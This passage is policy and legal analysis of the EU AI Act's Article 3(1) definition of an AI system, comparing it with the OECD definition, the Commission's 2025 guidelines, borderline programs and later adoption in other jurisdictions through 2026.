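The EU institutions reached political agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD's decision, and the member states' ambassadors approved the full text on 2 February 2024. *A historical day for the AI Act*, a note from the Danish employers' organisation Dansk Industri, gives the definition as it stood that day. The definition in the final Act, Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, differs only in minor points of grammar.

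| Element | 2023 definition | Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | The same |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | The same |
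| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The same |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The same |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The same |

The two definitions differ in substance only on autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD puts both in its second sentence, which describes AI systems in general. Article 3(1) has a single sentence, so everything in it describes the individual system a regulator is looking at.

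The Act kept the 2019 phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which had come in through Parliament's text. The OECD had dropped it because it could suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time. On that reading, Article 3(1) would cover a car that can switch between assisted and automatic driving, but not a credit-scoring tool with a fixed degree of independence. The legislators clearly did not intend this. Recital 12 explains that AI systems have "some degree of independence" from human involvement, so a fixed level is enough. But the recital also excludes programs with no autonomy from the Act, whereas the OECD's second sentence sets no minimum.

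The phrase "may exhibit" makes adaptiveness optional, so a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release is still an AI system under both the OECD definition and the Act. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change "while in use", which is narrower than the OECD memorandum's "before or after deployment". Under the Act's description, a machine-learning system does not count as adaptive just because it changed during training.

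### The recital on simpler software

The recital on the definition was Recital 6 in the early 2024 text and is Recital 12 in the final Act. Without naming the OECD, it calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on" AI, to ensure legal certainty and encourage convergence and wide acceptance.

The recital also preserves much of what the Council of the EU dropped from the article. It requires the definition to distinguish AI from simpler traditional software, and it repeats the 2022 exclusion of systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also keeps machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as the techniques that make inference possible. The capacity to infer must go beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", a phrase from the Slovenian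 compromise of 2021.

The recital describes inference much as the OECD memorandum does, covering both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. But the OECD wants to include symbolic systems generally, whereas the recital includes those that reason from knowledge people have encoded and excludes those that only execute human-written rules. Under the recital, an expert system that combines hundreds of medical rules to reach a diagnosis probably qualifies, and a payroll program that applies fixed tax bands does not. A program that works through a long chain of human-written eligibility rules for a benefit could be argued either way.

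In a statement for the minutes on the day the ambassadors approved the Act, the Slovak Republic (2024) encouraged the Commission to clarify the definition further, since the Act's precise scope was "key to a successful and predictable AI ecosystem". It added that any clarification would have to be closely aligned with the work of international organisations "such as OECD", whereas the recital had not named the OECD.

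Slovakia's statement does not bind the Commission, and no other government signed it. Slovakia's expert negotiator also worked on AI at the OECD, whose digital committee had approved the memorandum seven weeks earlier but had not yet published it. If the Commission followed Slovakia's request, the memorandum would influence how regulators read the AI Act, which never mentions it. The Commission issued its guidelines on the definition a year later, in February 2025.

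## How the shared wording has been read and used since 2024

Slovakia got much of what it had asked for. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) cite the OECD memorandum for the division of a system's life into building and use phases, and give the OECD's reason for listing "content" separately. But they exclude from the AI Act some programs that the memorandum counts as AI.

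### The guidelines and their legal status

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 3(1), which took effect on 2 February 2025 together with the Act's bans on certain practices. Four days later the Commission approved the content of draft guidelines, and most early commentary discusses that draft. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that relies on the guidelines could still lose in court, although a national regulator would probably hesitate to penalise it.

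The European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. An element may be present in only one of the two phases, building or use. Most of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute. Adaptiveness is optional, and a program that needs a person to type in its input is still autonomous enough if nobody dictates the output.

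The guidelines seem to contain a slip about outputs. The memorandum ranks predictions as the least autonomous output, but the Commission writes that they "require the least human involvement", which reverses the ranking. A few paragraphs later, the Commission describes decisions as fully automated.

The definition relies almost entirely on inference to separate AI from other software, and the Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition". Like the memorandum, the Commission's guidelines recognise both the usual and the extended sense of the word. But they tie the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase and to the use of "AI techniques", which are the two groups in Recital 12, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so a program that merely turns an input into an output does not qualify.

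### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines describe four classes of system that fall, or may fall, outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

| Class | Examples | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | A learned shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation; a model that predicts satellite traffic to allocate bandwidth | They improve computing performance and do not go beyond basic data processing |
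| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule achieves the same performance |

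The chess example conflicts with the OECD's use of Deep Blue as an example of AI, because Deep Blue searched ahead and scored positions in much the same way. On the European Commission's description, Deep Blue would be a classical heuristic and so would not be AI under the AI Act. Margaret Mitchell complained that the OECD wording covers traditional forecasting. The Commission's weather example goes further than her complaint, because it excludes a forecasting system even when the system uses machine learning to approximate clouds and turbulence.

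The Commission also suggests that long-established use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing. This is a strange test for AI, which dates from the 1950s. Neural networks, which nobody proposes to exempt, have also been in use for decades.

### Three borderline programs under both readings

An estate agent might use linear regression to estimate the price of a flat from its floor area. The method fits the formula *price = a + b × area* to past sales, choosing the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Under the memorandum this is an AI system, because the fitting procedure derives a model from data, the objective is explicit and the output is a prediction. The memorandum's examples of systems with explicit objectives include simple classifiers, which are no more sophisticated.

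The guidelines leave unclear whether the estate agent's regression is an AI system. Its formula is learned from examples with known answers, which fits the European Commission's description of supervised learning, one of the AI techniques it lists. But the Commission also names linear and logistic regression as traditional optimisation methods, and excludes systems that accelerate or approximate them. It adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The estate agent's regression is excluded if "those models" means the regressions themselves, but may still count as an AI system if the phrase means the systems that accelerate or approximate them, as the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, assumes.

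This matters most for logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and is common in decisions about people. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression remains within the Act when an authority uses it to assess eligibility for benefits, because this use involves adjusting a decision-making model. The ICCL also finds a contradiction with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer takes an AI system beyond basic data processing. The ICCL's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since the Act classes assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. However, it makes the answer depend partly on use, whereas Article 3(1) is supposed to settle whether something is an AI system before its use is considered.

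The pattern is different for a route optimiser. A delivery company looking for the shortest trip through fifteen addresses can use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. To find the shortest route that visits a group of addresses and ends at D, the program tries each of the other addresses as the second-last stop. For each one, it adds the distance from that stop to D to the length of the shortest route that ends at that stop and visits every address in the group except D, then keeps the smallest total. Planning algorithms and dynamic programming are both among the memorandum's examples, so the optimiser falls within the definition.

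The program probably also counts as an AI system under the guidelines, because the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques. But if the company switches to a rule of thumb, such as always driving to the nearest unvisited address, the program becomes a classical heuristic and no longer counts. If the company instead adds a machine-learning model that predicts traffic, the optimiser becomes more like the satellite system in the table, which allocates bandwidth about as well as established methods do. There may therefore be a stronger case for excluding the version with machine learning from a law on AI than for excluding the exact version without it.

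The third program checks whether people qualify for a benefit by comparing their age, income and household size with thresholds in a statute. The OECD memorandum covers it because the OECD wants to include systems that work from explicit rules, and this one derives an output from an input. The Commission's guidelines exclude it because they treat programs with fixed human-written rules as basic data processing. If a contractor rewrote the same thresholds as conditions for an inference engine, a general program that chains facts and rules together to reach conclusions, the checker would arguably become an AI system under the guidelines, which list such engines as an AI technique, even though every applicant would get the same answer as before.

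*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) discussed this difficulty before the Commission published its guidelines. It classes a Java compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, as outside the Act however complicated its logic, because the compiler does not infer how to decide its outputs. But it also reports the argument that the law does not specify how complex a rule-based system must be to come into scope. The guidelines do not specify this either.

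These differences all come from Recital 12, which excludes simpler software and has no counterpart in the Recommendation, and from the Commission's attempt to define classes of program based on that recital. The wording of the two definitions agrees on objectives, inference and outputs.

### Objections from engineers, scholars and practitioners

A team of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa applied the February draft to robotic knee and ankle prostheses the engineers were developing. In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues describe about ten hours of workshops in March and April 2025, in which the engineers checked the lawyers' interpretations against their own use of the terms. Each prosthesis has three layers of control. The lowest adjusts the motor's current. The middle one calculates how much torque the joint needs, using a model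 the team trained on data from healthy people. The highest selects the task, such as walking on level ground or climbing stairs, which a human operator currently does by hand.

The layers have different degrees of autonomy, and the guidelines don't explain how to combine them. The Commission, following Recital 12, equates adaptiveness with self-learning, but a prosthesis that switches to another set of parameters when its wearer reaches the stairs adapts without learning. Rossi and colleagues add that "simple", "basic" and "traditional" have no standard meaning in engineering, and that "basic data processing" is close to a tautology because the Commission partly defines it as processing without AI techniques.

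Their most damaging criticism concerns the exclusion for simple prediction, which depends on a system's "performance". The word could refer to accuracy or to behaviour, and the Commission sets no benchmark for either, so a developer cannot tell what to measure or whether the exclusion applies. By contrast, Rossi and colleagues find the exclusion for optimisation clear, although that passage troubles the ICCL. Their exercise was small, and they present the results as preliminary. Still, even with the engineers present, they could not decide whether the prostheses were AI systems. The classification matters because, as medical devices, prostheses that counted as AI systems would be high-risk and would have to satisfy two EU regulations at once.

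In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, accepted by the *Journal of European Public Policy*, Tomic and Stimac (2025) attribute the trouble to the EU's choice of a mainly conceptual definition. Such a definition establishes what regulators have authority over, but they argue that regulators also need an operational definition for their daily work, which should rest on a system's immutable components. The guidelines illustrate the risk of relying on mutable features, since a method's record of use and its performance relative to a simple rule can both change while the program stays the same. However, an operational test precise enough to apply mechanically may go out of date, as the Commission's 2021 list of techniques threatened to do.

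Practitioners worry that providers might avoid their obligations by claiming that their model is too simple to be AI. In *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, a post for the Dutch IT company Conclusion, Spinhoven (2025) observes that the Commission first discusses machine learning as the typical AI technique and then excludes some machine-learning systems. The worry seems realistic, because a provider normally makes the first assessment of its own product.

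Data protection officers have been less critical. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the confederation of European data protection organisations, goes through the seven elements without objecting to any of them. But its conclusion lists "statistical methods" among the techniques used to build AI systems. The category of statistical approaches was dropped along with the 2021 annex, and neither Recital 12 nor the guidelines restore it. Specialists writing a practical guide still included such methods, which suggests that the boundary is not easy to remember, let alone apply.

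### Leaving the definition broad and narrowing by use

One reply to all this is that the boundary rarely matters. Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, agree that the guidelines leave a large grey area, but describe the Act as "inch wide; mile deep": it regulates a few uses heavily and most others hardly at all. The technology needed for the regulated uses will often clearly be AI, they argue, and elsewhere the question is "largely academic". The European Commission itself expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. (This is slightly too strong, because the Act's provision on AI literacy, which concerns staff training, applies to AI systems generally.)

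The argument supports a broad definition, as it did during the drafting of the Act, but it is a weaker defence of the guidelines. Deciding who gets a benefit or a loan doesn't require sophisticated technology and is often done with regression or hand-written rules. If the definition leaves a system out, the rules on high-risk uses don't apply to it, however sensitive the decisions it is used for.

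Colorado's AI law, as the governor signed it in May 2024, shows how a law can narrow its scope by use. Its definition of an AI system is as broad as the OECD's, but it excluded spreadsheets, calculators and databases from the high-risk category unless they made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices was therefore free of the high-risk duties, while one that ranks tenants might not be. Courts would still have had to decide what "substantial" means, but that question concerns the effect on a person, which the law was meant to regulate.

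### Adoption outside the EU

The closest copy of the 2023 definition is in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and commits the states that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It reproduces both sentences with little change except that outputs "may", rather than "can", influence environments. The treaty's explanatory report credits the OECD's text of November 2023, but also contrasts AI with simpler software based on rules that people have written, in the language of the EU's Recital 12. States that join the convention therefore accept the OECD's words with something close to the EU's explanation of them.

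Several American states have also followed the new wording. Colorado's 2024 law, an Illinois law of the same year on AI in employment and the Texas AI law of 2025 all refer to explicit or implicit objectives, to inferring how to generate outputs, and to physical or virtual environments. They omit the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD and EU definitions share the remaining phrases, so the texts alone do not show which one these states copied. California's general definition, adopted in September 2024, suggests the OECD as its source, because it describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which is nearer to the OECD's second sentence than to Article 3(1).

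United States federal law still uses the 2019 wording. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 refers to "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments". It also describes perceiving environments, abstracting them into models and formulating options, in a sentence that closely resembles the longer version of the OECD's original definition. Texas state law uses the 2023 wording, so a company there can be subject to both versions.

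South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines wording from the 2019 and 2023 definitions. In English translation, it describes AI systems as inferring outputs and having varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness, as in the 2023 definition, but it keeps "given" objectives and "real" environments from the 2019 one. Its list of outputs omits "content", though the list is open and the act covers generative AI separately.

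### The position in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act but left Article 3(1) unchanged. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only changes to Article 3 are new definitions of small and mid-sized companies and a revised definition of "safety component", a term used in deciding which systems are high-risk.

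Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), writing for the Federation of German Industries in February, proposed that Article 3 make adaptivity an essential characteristic of AI, to distinguish it from static software that product law already covers. They described adaptivity as the capacity to adjust parameters or behaviour in response to a changing environment or new input. If that means learning in use, the change would have removed most chatbots from the Act's scope. If responding differently to new input is enough, a thermostat would meet the requirement. Either way, Article 3(1) would have differed from the OECD definition, under which a system with no adaptiveness still qualifies.

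The legislators narrowed the high-risk category instead. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the old definition of "safety component" risked extending that category too far. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This change narrows the category by what systems are used for, so it does not resolve the ambiguity about regression and rule-based systems.

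The guidelines have not changed much either. They were to evolve with practical experience, according to *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, a February 2025 report by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The July 2025 version appears to be the latest, and it keeps the passages on performance and optimisation that Rossi and colleagues examined in the draft. One footnote still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for exempting systems already on the market, a date set before the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

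The OECD Recommendation as published in September 2026 contains the 2023 definition unchanged, and its background note records no revision after May 2024. Delegates may have begun to discuss another revision, since their last discussion ran for a year before the Council adopted anything. The digital committee must report on the Recommendation "regularly", but the text sets no date for the next report.
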